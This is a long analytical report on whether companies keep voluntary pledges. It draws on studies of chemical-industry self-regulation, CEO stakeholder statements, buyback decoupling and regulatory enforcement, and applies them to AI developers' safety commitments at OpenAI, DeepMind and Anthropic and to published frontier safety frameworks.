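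*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The study weighted each plant's toxic emissions by the toxicity of the chemicals, then compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of its size and branch of the industry.

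Members did not clean up faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison, they improved more slowly by a statistically significant margin. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test is weak because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. There is fairly good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but not that it slowed it.

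The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over these years. After 1990, non-members reduced their emissions faster than before, while members kept roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, it did some good that a comparison with non-members would hide. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or improved in ways the data on toxic releases didn't capture, such as preparing for accidents.

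### One statement, two verdicts

On August 19, 2019, a group of 181 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, an association of large American companies, signed a statement that a corporation should serve its workers, customers and communities as well as its shareholders. The statement contained no numbers or deadlines. Two teams later reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether the signatories' companies behaved better than others.

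Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other listed companies, giving more weight to those that resembled the signatories in size, profitability and other respects. They measured violations by federal penalties of more than $5,000 in 2018, before the statement, and in 2020, after it. A signatory was 21 percentage points more likely than a comparable company to have broken some federal rule in a given year. The gap was 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental ones. It did not shrink significantly after the signing, and comparing the two years before with the two years after gave the same result.

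Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, relied mostly on commercial ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Signatories scored higher than other public companies in both 2019 and 2021. Signing also predicted further improvement in the scores for treatment of communities and, less robustly, of workers, but not in the environmental scores. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were nearly two percentage points more likely than other companies to leave Russia.

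The two sets of findings can both be true. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher ESG ratings than their peers. They cite earlier research, some of it their own, in which these ratings rose with the amount companies disclosed but did not correlate with their violations or emissions. A company that publishes a lot about its treatment of workers can therefore score well while inspectors keep fining it. Violations are the better measure of conduct here, though an imperfect one. Most of the penalties were small, and the signatories were no worse than their peers on major labour settlements or securities cases. The period after signing was also short and included the pandemic.

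Leaving Russia is harder to dismiss because it was costly. Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing was a costly signal, because an insincere executive was more likely to do something later that would expose the company to public shaming. If that was the mechanism, its effect was small. It may also work best in cases like the invasion, where public attention was high and each company's choice was easy to see.

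AI scorecards that rely on public documents, such as Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments, have the same problem. They may be better at predicting how much a developer will publish next year than whether it will delay a release.

### Who signs, and what they get for it

In all three comparisons, the companies that made pledges tended to have worse records than those that didn't. Members of Responsible Care polluted more than other companies of their size and type. The Roundtable's signatories had more violations than their peers. Before the banking alliance existed, its future members had 1.4 percent of their worldwide lending in mining, which includes coal, oil and gas, compared with 0.5 percent for other banks.

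There are innocent reasons for this. The banks that joined were far larger than those that didn't, with average assets of about 446 billion euros against 30 billion, and large banks finance large mines. The first members of Responsible Care seem mostly to have joined the trade association for other reasons and then had to accept the codes, but companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than their sectors. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from sincerely trying to improve. But there is little sign in the later data that signatories improved more than non-signatories.

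King and Lenox offer a less flattering explanation. If an association can't keep bad performers out, some may join to hide among the good ones. If it can't check what members do, they may adopt the standard on paper without doing the work it requires. Outsiders reward members anyway. After joining the banking alliance, a bank's overall ESG rating rose on average by more than half a notch, where one notch is a step such as AA to AAA. Its environmental score rose by 0.77 on a ten-point scale, although Sastry and colleagues found no change in its lending.

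A company's signature on a joint pledge with no entry test and no penalty is therefore little evidence that it will keep its promises, and may even be evidence that it won't (a likelihood ratio near 1, possibly below). The Seoul commitments were roughly this kind of pledge, though they set a deadline for publishing a safety framework, and outsiders could check whether signers met it.

### When a policy is only for show

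Management scholars call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a policy for show without changing its practice. When judging a developer's record, it helps to know whether a company that has done this once will do it again. *Decoupling policy from practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examined this question using share buybacks at large American corporations in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

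In a buyback, a company purchases its own shares from investors. Corporations were then under pressure to show that they had their managers under control, and announcing a buyback was one way to do so, since managers can't waste money that has been returned to shareholders. Baker, Veit and Powell note in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that share prices typically rise at the announcement. Some companies later buy fewer shares than they announced, or none at all. A buyback announcement, like a safety promise, can benefit a company before it has to do what it said it would. Researchers can compare the amount bought with the amount announced, but most safety promises don't produce a figure they can check in this way.

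Westphal and Zajac followed buyback programmes over six years and asked why some companies carried them out while others only announced them, which is known as decoupling. Decoupling was more likely when top executives had power over the board, which let them resist pressure for real change. It was also more likely when powerful people in the company had reason to know, from social ties or experience, that it was possible.

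The part about experience comes closest in this literature to directly testing whether past decoupling predicts more decoupling, and it found that it does. The explanation has more to do with what executives learn than with their character. Executives who have seen a company announce a policy, win approval and suffer nothing for ignoring it have learned how little outsiders check. They can apply that lesson to other policies, and it can spread through social ties to companies that have never decoupled anything. If this is right, catching the first empty policy matters a good deal, because it changes what the executives learn. Outsiders also have a reason to look at a developer's board as well as its record, since a board that can overrule the chief executive is some protection against empty promises, even at a company with a short history.

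Buybacks are an imperfect test, because a company may abandon one for good reasons, such as a rise in its share price or a need for cash. Deliberate deception also seems uncommon. *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), a report on research by the finance professor David Ikenberry, describes "phantom" programmes as real but rare and attributes most buybacks to sound economic motives.

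A single past offence predicts less when such offences are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of announced programmes are for show, and that a company that has announced one like this before is three times as likely as average to do it again. Its next programme would still be genuine 85 percent of the time. An outsider who learns that an AI developer once ignored its own safety policy has good reason to check the next one closely, but would usually be wrong to assume that it is empty too.

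### Whether good works lead to later misconduct

Decoupling can make a good record meaningless. Some psychologists have proposed that good conduct even makes later misconduct more likely, because people feel they have earned some leeway. They call this moral licensing. If the effect were strong in companies, a developer's good conduct would be a reason to trust it less.

Ormiston and Wong (2013) studied 49 Fortune 500 companies in *License to Ill*. Companies with a stronger record of socially responsible conduct tended to treat the people affected by their business worse later. The link was stronger where the chief executive took care to appear moral in public. Ormiston and Wong concluded that good works gave leaders a kind of moral credit, which they then used to excuse worse conduct.

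The sample is only 49 companies, and they were not randomly assigned to do good works. Large, visible companies may run more charitable programmes and also attract more scrutiny, which could explain some of the pattern without any moral licensing. The experimental evidence concerns individuals. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 comparisons and estimated a modest effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. The effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, a common sign that weaker results are less likely to be published.

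The corporate studies allow a rough check for moral licensing. If signing the Roundtable statement had licensed misconduct, the signatories' violations should have risen relative to those of their peers, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no significant change in either direction. The slower improvement of Responsible Care's members is consistent with licensing, but equally consistent with companies joining for protection and then relaxing. On this evidence, moral licensing is too uncertain to justify marking a developer down for its good deeds. It is at most a reason not to excuse a lapse in one area because of generosity in another.

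### A case where self-regulation worked

The American nuclear industry regulated itself more successfully than the chemical industry did. Its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to hold one another to safety standards. King and Lenox report that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

Some of the obvious explanations for the difference apply to both industries. In each, the companies shared a public reputation, so a disaster at any plant would hurt them all. Each industry also worked through an association of its own members and wrote standards in response to public fear. Shared danger and good intentions evidently weren't enough for the chemical companies.

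The nuclear companies also had a regulator that could shut them down. Twice the institute gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a member, and one of these led to a shutdown order. The industry also had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent money on safety had less fear of losing business to one that didn't. A comparison of two industries can't show which of these differences mattered most, and Rees had no comparison group of unregulated nuclear plants. King and Lenox put most weight on penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but don't belong to the industry.

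By 2002, the industry had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside checks among the marks of successful programmes, along with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. The changes to Responsible Care came after the period that he and Lenox studied, so their results don't show whether the revised programme worked.

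### What predicted follow-through

The emissions targets offer the best material for comparing companies that kept a pledge with companies that didn't. Companies that missed or dropped a target had more often been behind schedule in the years before, measured against steady progress from the starting date to the deadline. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to check, well before a model reaches a dangerous capability, whether the promised safeguards are on schedule.

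The cost of compliance also mattered. Companies in health care, finance, property and information technology met their targets most often, and those in materials and energy least often. Only two energy companies recorded a failure, but about 39 percent stopped reporting on their targets. Companies with more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail, so the difficulty seems to have depended more on the type of business than on the size of the target.

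Companies that got more press coverage on greenhouse gases met more of their targets and dropped fewer, and in countries with a freer press, fewer targets failed or disappeared. Press attention may push companies to keep their pledges, but companies that are already cutting emissions may also attract more coverage.

In countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, 57 percent met their targets, compared with 71 percent elsewhere. Most of the difference came from targets that disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may prefer to drop a target when missing it would be embarrassing. Alternatively, companies in the other countries may have exaggerated their success. Just as those companies had a reason to drop targets, AI developers under California's SB 53 have a reason to loosen a safety framework rather than break it, but they must announce the change.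 CDP required no such announcement from the 320 companies.

These rates may not apply to AI. Companies measure carbon dioxide in a common unit, but an AI developer usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most of the more than a thousand companies in the emissions study get little scrutiny, while only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, and journalists follow the leading ones closely. A missed safety promise would probably get more attention than a missed emissions target, and the experience of FedEx and Kraft Heinz suggests that attention can lead to a penalty.

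The largest difference is the cost of compliance. The average emissions target was a cut of about a quarter over several years, and some of the energy-saving measures would have paid for themselves. A pause would probably cost a developer far more, and all at once. But a developer that believes its own warnings has a reason to stop that few emitters have, because the catastrophe it fears could destroy the company along with everyone else.

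## How long a record stays relevant when managers, owners and incentives change

OpenAI's record goes back to 2015, but most of the directors and many of the safety researchers from its early years have left. It was first funded by donations and now has shareholders. Outsiders have to decide how much weight to give the early record. Environmental and workplace-safety regulators face the same problem with factories that change owners and managers, and they have data on thousands of such factories.

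### Whether past violations predict later ones

Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, followed 1,001 large American industrial plants that discharge wastewater. Between January 2000 and May 2006, about 3.1 percent of the plants seriously violated their pollution limits in an average month. If every plant had faced that same risk every month, about 91 percent would have violated at least once in the 77 months. Only about 33 percent did, and those plants averaged about seven months of violation each.

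So the same plants kept violating, though the figures exaggerate this somewhat. A plant can count as a serious violator by exceeding its limits repeatedly over several months, so one long breakdown may appear as several violations. But there is also a sign that the plants really differed, because heavy rain predicted violations at plants that seldom violated but not at those that violated often, in at least four months. The occasional violators seem to have been partly unlucky, while the frequent ones had some steadier problem.

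Companies with violations at one plant often have them at others. Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, studied 7,379 plants in Texas from 2012 to 2020 and compared the violations inspectors found at each plant with those they found at the same owner's other plants. The correlation was 0.504, so one plant's record accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the others'. That is still enough to justify considering a developer's conduct in one area when judging it in another.

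The most detailed predictions are of injuries, not violations. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, in a model that predicted how many serious injuries a workplace would have per year over roughly the next five years. For workplaces whose data had not been used to build the model, its predictions accounted for about 70 percent of the variation.

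The predictions relied heavily on past injuries, but also on working hours, industry, region and how promptly the company paid its bills. Some of the accuracy comes from size, since a big workplace has more injuries every year. The predictors listed in the appendix by Johnson and colleagues don't include a workplace's own past violations. The study is therefore good evidence that dangerous workplaces tend to stay dangerous for several years, but it doesn't show that companies that break rules keep breaking them.

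It also has something to say about how much of the past to use. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA chose workplaces for inspection by their injury rate in a single year, two years earlier. According to the figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), the agency would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries if it had sent the same number of inspectors to the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years. Machine learning raised this only to 2.1 or 2.2 times. One bad year may be a fluke, and four bad years probably aren't. (Some of the gain may come from counting injuries instead of rates, which favours large workplaces.)

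All of this assumes that the record is accurate. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) describes how targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully. This targeting also misses firms that under-report injuries and firms whose hazards haven't yet hurt anyone badly. OSHA's current criteria partly allow for this. Claims Journal (2025) reported that a workplace can be inspected if its injury rate is high, rising or markedly below the industry average, or if it failed to submit its figures. Likewise, an AI developer that has never reported an incident may be very safe, or it may have had incidents it didn't report.

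### What a violation changes

A past violation can predict later ones because it identifies a company that was always more likely to break the rules. But the violation may also change the company. Managers may take more care if a regulator punishes the company, or learn that they can get away with violations if nobody does. Westphal and Zajac suggested that executives learned this way when they had seen companies announce share buybacks successfully without carrying them out.

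In the Texas data, plants with worse records face more inspections. When Leisten and Vreugdenhil compared different plants, those facing more inspections had about as many violations as the rest. Two effects seemed to cancel out, since bad plants violate more but the threat of inspection restrains them. To separate these effects, the researchers compared each plant with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences between plants. Violations fell when the threat rose. The researchers estimated that moving from a clean record to one among the worst 1 percent would lower the number of violations at an inspected plant by about 0.8. An average inspection finds about two.

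Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't establish cause, and they built a model of how firms respond to the rules. In the model, they gave the regulator extra inspections and compared ways of using them on firms with several plants. Targeting firms whose overall records were bad reduced the harm from pollution, as the regulator weighs it, by 76 percent more than untargeted inspections did. About 9 percentage points of this came from learning where to look, and the other 67 or so came from deterrence, since firms knew that a violation at one plant would bring inspectors to all of them.

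If AI developers respond in the same way, scoring their conduct helps mainly because they know they are being scored, so they need to know the scoring rules in advance. In the OSHA programme, workplaces just above the cutoff for the inspection list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below, yet Johnson and colleagues found no sign that they became safer in response to the threat of inspection. OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived. The inspections themselves reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over five years.

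A good record is also a poor reason to drop the threat of punishment. In the waste-water study, frequent violators paid about six times as much per violation as other plants. But Shimshack and Ward calculated that an extra unit of enforcement would prevent about ten times as many violations if regulators aimed it at the plants that seldom violated instead. Maintaining a threat against a plant that usually complies takes few resources because the regulator rarely has to carry it out.

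A new owner seems to affect a plant's compliance less than one might expect. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) cite earlier research which found that plants belonging to the same firm had similar compliance, but that changes of corporate ownership and restructuring had little effect on it. This may be because buyers often keep the plant's managers and equipment. Shimshack and Ward treat a plant's character as fixed over the six years they studied, though they accept that new management or equipment might change it. A change of owner is therefore a reason to find out who now makes the decisions, but it does not by itself justify discarding the record.

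### How quickly a record should fade

None of these studies measures how quickly a company's character changes, but a simple calculation shows what follows from a guess. Suppose that each year there is a probability s that nothing has happened to reset the company's character. If an outsider once thought the company reliable with probability P, and would give an unknown company a probability B, then after n years the estimate should be

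sⁿ × P + (1 − sⁿ) × B

With a 10 percent chance of a reset each year, s is 0.9. The table uses this value, with B set at 50 percent, for the earlier example of a developer that delayed a profitable release to finish its safeguards and for a developer that declined to delay.

| Years since the conduct | Developer that delayed | Developer that did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 31% |
| 5 | 71% | 39% |
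| 10 | 62% | 43% |
| 20 | 54% | 48% |

The 10 percent figure is invented, and real resets tend to come all at once, when a founder leaves or a company is sold. If an outsider thought a new chief executive had an even chance of changing everything, the 86 percent would drop to 68 on the day of the appointment. The calculation treats good and bad records alike, so a company that wants outsiders to discount its old lapses because it has new managers should expect them to discount its past good conduct too.

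### How prosecutors, judges and procurement officers weigh the past

The US Sentencing Guidelines give a company's past misconduct less weight as it ages. Under section 8C2.5(c), a convicted company gets two extra culpability points if it committed any part of the offence less than five years after a criminal adjudication for similar misconduct, one if the gap was less than ten years, and none after that. Civil or administrative findings also count if they cover at least two separate instances of similar misconduct. Companies start with five points, which puts the fine at 1 to 2 times a base amount. Two more points raise that range to 1.4 to 2.8 times.

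The guidelines define similar misconduct by what the company did, regardless of which law it broke, so an earlier Medicare fraud counts against a company that commits another kind of fraud. Under the guidelines, a business keeps its record through a merger or reorganisation, but a buyer that takes only the physical assets doesn't inherit it. If a company has separately managed lines of business, only the record of the line involved in the offence counts. These provisions date from 1991.

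In 2021 the Justice Department told prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company to consider all of its past misconduct, however different from the present case. A September 2022 memorandum by Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, added that prosecutors should generally give less weight to criminal cases that ended more than ten years before the new misconduct, and to civil and regulatory cases that ended more than five years before it. Past misconduct counts for more if it happened under the same managers or had the same root cause as the new misconduct. An acquired company's past misconduct counts for less if the buyer fixed the cause and brought the company into a sound compliance programme before the new misconduct occurred.

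In May 2025 the department's Criminal Division narrowed one use of this history. A company that reports its own crime, cooperates and repairs the harm can usually avoid prosecution, but it may lose that assurance if there are aggravating circumstances. The division's earlier policy listed repeat offending as one of these circumstances in general terms, and the revised policy specified a criminal case within the last five years over similar misconduct by the same entity.

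Federal procurement officers have the task closest to deciding whether to rely on a safety promise, because they need to predict performance rather than assign blame. The Federal Acquisition Regulation long required them to consider how current and relevant the information on a bidder's past performance was, along with its source, its context and the general trend in performance. They were also to consider predecessor companies and key staff where relevant, and to rate a bidder with no relevant record neither favourably nor unfavourably. These rules predate a rewrite of the whole regulation that President Trump ordered in April 2025. Agencies began adopting the shorter replacement text that year.

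Texas's environmental regulator uses a formula to score each plant on its last five years of violations and inspections. Violations count for less as they age and eventually drop out of the score. The regulator adjusts for the plant's complexity, so that a complicated plant doesn't score worse merely because more rules apply to it. It then averages the scores of all the plants a firm owns, and raises the firm's fines by 10 percent if the average is bad or lowers them by 10 percent if it is very good. AI scorecards could make a similar adjustment for the number of promises, since a developer with forty published promises has more chances to miss one than a developer with four.

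All of these rules give weight to recent conduct, and under most of them it also matters whether that conduct resembles the conduct at issue and whether the same business or people were responsible. They give much less weight to whether the company now has more to gain from misbehaving. The procurement test of relevance comes closest to covering this, because officers commonly ask whether earlier contracts were of similar size and difficulty. AI developers may have to give up far more to keep their promises in the future, so a change in incentives matters at least as much as the age of the record.

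### OpenAI after its board crisis

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days, Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were set to leave the board. OpenAI later announced that a law firm's review had found that the board dismissed Altman over a breakdown of trust, not over concerns about product safety.

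The crisis is therefore weak evidence about whether Altman would keep a safety promise, but much stronger evidence about whether OpenAI's board could have made him keep one. The directors were formally bound to a charitable mission and could dismiss the chief executive at will, but in practice the staff and investors could reverse their decision. Anyone who had relied on OpenAI's old structure had reason that week to think the company less likely to keep its safety promises.

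The people who did the safety work then began to leave. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling AI much more capable than people, resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". John Schulman, a co-founder, left for Anthropic in August, and Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very capable AI, left in October.

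A developer's capacity to keep its promises depends partly on experienced staff, and OpenAI had lost some of them. The departures therefore matter even to someone who doubts Leike's account. A procurement officer who had rated a bidder highly because of its key staff would reconsider the rating if some of them left. OpenAI could hire others, though, and people who resign over a disagreement are not a fair sample of opinion inside a company.

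In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Investors exchanged capped returns for ordinary shares. The plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who obtained safety commitments, including that a committee of the nonprofit's board could halt a release.

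By the logic of the sentencing guidelines, the new corporation inherits the old one's record, good and bad, because the business is the same. The chief executive is also the same, so promises kept or missed under him since 2019 still count. Conduct that depended on the old board or the departed researchers should count for less. Investors could now gain more from a broken safety promise because their returns are no longer capped. The committee's formal power to stop a release is a new safeguard, but it doesn't show that the committee could prevail where the 2023 board failed.

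### DeepMind's missing ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. According to press reports at the time, DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google didn't publish the board's membership or decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether it had kept the promise. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had also spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, which Google refused. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind, which now builds the company's commercial models.

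Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, still runs DeepMind, so the same-management test is partly met, but he has not had the final say since the sale. The finding that changes of ownership had little effect on environmental compliance is only limited reassurance here, because pollution law applies to whoever owns the plant and a regulator can enforce it. When a buyer makes a promise to a company's founders during a sale, few others can enforce it, and the founders now work for the buyer.

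Most of the official rules would give the episode little weight because more than a decade has passed. But it still offers the practical lesson that promises made during an acquisition deserve more trust if someone outside the merged company has the text and the right to enforce it.

### Anthropic's move to the frontier

Anthropic has had no comparable change of leaders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other founders have run it since they left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. But its position in the market has changed. In March 2023 the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it. It released Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A year later it launched Claude 3 Opus, which it described as outperforming its peers on most common tests.

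Anthropic's early restraint keeps almost all its relevance if the test is whether the same people manage the company, but less if the test is whether its incentives are the same. A small company with few customers gives up less by waiting than a leading one with large investors and a rival about to release a competing model. Some of Anthropic's early restraint may have required sacrifice, but it doesn't show what the company would do once waiting means losing the lead.

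In an interview with Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who joined Anthropic, argued that the company is managing to race to win while putting safety first. He rejected the idea that every developer wishes it could slow down but feels forced to compete. He may be right about Anthropic. But if the other developers don't want to slow down, a company that does will lose a lot by stopping, and its conduct while it was behind its rivals is even weaker evidence of whether it would stop.

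### Samin's case against Anthropic

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, published an argument that Anthropic is untrustworthy and that its employees should demand stronger governance or consider no longer working to make its models more capable. He wanted governance that would not depend on trustworthy leaders.

Samin reports that Amodei gave early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, the impression that Anthropic would not release models ahead of its competitors. He writes that the company later did so without ever clearly announcing that its policy had changed. He also cites its March 2023 statement that it should act as if AI might be very hard to make safe, unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. He could find no account of how the company would decide that AI was that hard to make safe, or what would then lead it to call for a halt.

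Samin has doubts about the people who are supposed to check Anthropic's leadership. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints some of the company's directors, but Samin suggests that an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent those directors from dismissing the chief executive. He adds that Anthropic loosened its scaling policy, sometimes without saying so, and lobbied to weaken bills that it might have been expected to support.

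One of his examples concerns severance agreements. Some departing employees had to promise not to criticise Anthropic and not to reveal that promise. After a critic disclosed the practice in 2024, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company was removing such terms and that anyone who had signed was free to say so. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his agreement had very explicitly forbidden him to discuss it, though Anthropic had since released him.

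Samin infers from this that Anthropic's leaders will find a reason to drop a promise when keeping it would mean falling behind. His main argument is that people who are simply learning should change their minds in both directions, but that Anthropic's changes have consistently made it more like an ordinary AI company.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things and that someone should collect them in one place. But he thought Samin had set out to lower trust in the company and had not tried hard enough to understand it. Leaders sometimes have to change their minds, so Ngo thought a critic should ask how far a gap between words and actions shows deception and how far it shows a change of mind. He also wanted critics to name the standard of behaviour they were comparing the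 company with, because "untrustworthy" could mean less trustworthy than other AI developers, than companies in general, or than a decent person.

He gave as an example Samin's claim that Anthropic was by then about as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. Readers couldn't tell whether this was a finding about staff numbers, computing power or executives' time, or meant only that both companies sell products. Another critic objected that it makes little sense to trust or distrust a company as a whole, because its executives, directors, staff and investors influence different decisions. The same critic nevertheless thought that Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting whether they would advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

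An Anthropic employee replied that he had private information that pointed to very different conclusions from Samin's, and that some of Samin's sources had lied about the company before. Outsiders can't check these claims or the anonymous sources on whom Samin partly relies. When a quotation attributed to an Anthropic employee turned out to be someone else's recollection, Samin corrected his text and apologised for including the quotation.

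### What the dispute establishes

Samin's argument about direction is better than his critics allowed, but it needs to count more changes. If six independent changes of mind were each equally likely to loosen or tighten a company's commitments, all six would loosen them only about once in 64 times. But if all six followed from one discovery, such as that rivals were moving faster than expected, they amount to one change of mind, and a single loosening is unremarkable. Samin also chose which changes to list. A fair count would include steps like Anthropic's in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 than to any earlier model.

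Ngo's demand for a standard helps to sort the charges. In the severance case, the standard is that a company should describe its own contracts accurately, and a named former employee says Anthropic didn't. That is useful evidence about candour, though it is only one episode and Anthropic withdrew the terms. Anthropic published no promise about the frontier against which to judge its conduct. The remaining charge is weaker and depends partly on recollections of private conversations. It is that leaders who knew people were relying on an impression should have told them when the plan changed. The charge about the trust is a conjecture about an agreement that Samin has not seen. Anthropic could settle it by publishing the text.

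A forecast of whether a developer will keep its promises doesn't need to separate deception from a change of mind, as Samin's critics want. An investor who relied on Anthropic to stay behind its competitors would have been wrong either way. The distinction does matter for deciding how to respond, because a developer that changes its mind openly, unlike a deceptive one, gives people time to protect themselves. It also matters for blame, and Samin's evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic's leaders intended to deceive anyone about staying behind competitors. His evidence also doesn't show that Anthropic is less reliable than its rivals, and he considers the other leading developers worse.

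His conclusion about governance is more convincing than his verdict on character. Even sincere leaders can change their minds under pressure, so it is reasonable to want someone who can hold them to a promise. But the formal power to dismiss a chief executive would not be enough, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023. Anthropic's directors would need the legal right to enforce a pause and enough support among employees and investors to keep their seats after using it.

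## Published safety plans and how well developers have followed them

Twelve AI developers have published a safety framework. Companies had agreed in Seoul to do so by the summit in France, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that seven of the twelve first published theirs around that summit, between February 3 and 17, 2025. Six other companies that had made the same promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no framework when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve. Publishing a framework therefore shows that a company could produce a document roughly on time, which some companies failed to do.

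A published safety plan shows little about what a company will do when the plan requires it to spend money or delay a model. A company can write a detailed plan and then rewrite it or ignore it, and researchers know far more about what these plans contain than about whether companies follow them.

### What the frameworks commit developers to

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall under four headings of equal weight: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. A framework could score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and it scored 0 if it didn't mention the matter. Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance.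 Two colleagues then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI's at 33. Cohere's scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational. But a company that copied the best existing passage on each criterion from other developers' frameworks would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised much more by using what others had already written.

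Gaps in the frameworks make it harder to check later whether developers kept their promises. All twelve frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk the company will accept. Most developers hedged their pause commitments with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". No developer promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

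Vague wording can also make a developer's record look better than it should. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" is hard to break, but Anthropic promised a round of tests every three months and was three days late. A precise framework is useful as evidence mainly because a company can visibly fail to follow it. The text alone is weak evidence, since an unreliable developer can write a precise framework too. A reliable developer is probably only slightly more likely than an unreliable one to publish a precise framework, because the unreliable one has more to fear from precise wording, especially now that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

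Some of the best passages came from companies with little to lose by writing them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a developer outside the five that Stelling and colleagues counted as leaders in capability. They suggest that such companies may face less pressure to put ambitious text into practice. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 percent. (SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.)

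They also warn that a framework may not match what the company does. Scores would underrate a developer with careful staff and a thin document, and overrate one that has a detailed document but follows it poorly. A company could also earn credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch anything. Public scoring may make this worse by giving companies a reason to write commitments just to raise their scores.

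### How long the promises last

A strong framework offers little protection if the company can rewrite it before it has to keep the difficult promises. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how developers change their promises and how openly they do it. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that could be retrieved, along with the developers' published explanations of their revisions. There were 43 files, including nine that a company had replaced with a different text under the same version label. Most of these replacements corrected typos or links, but in early 2025 Meta narrowed the range of models its framework covers without changing the version number.

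Seven developers had revised their frameworks at least once under a new label, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 12 of these pairs for the main results. Five of the other seven were Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

Zhu defined a commitment as a sentence in which the developer binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had left it unchanged, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the newer version for commitments that the older one lacked. The comparison produced 710 entries. Zhu considered a change material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company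 would disclose or what would follow from a test result. If a change both tightened and loosened a commitment, Zhu recorded it as a weakening.

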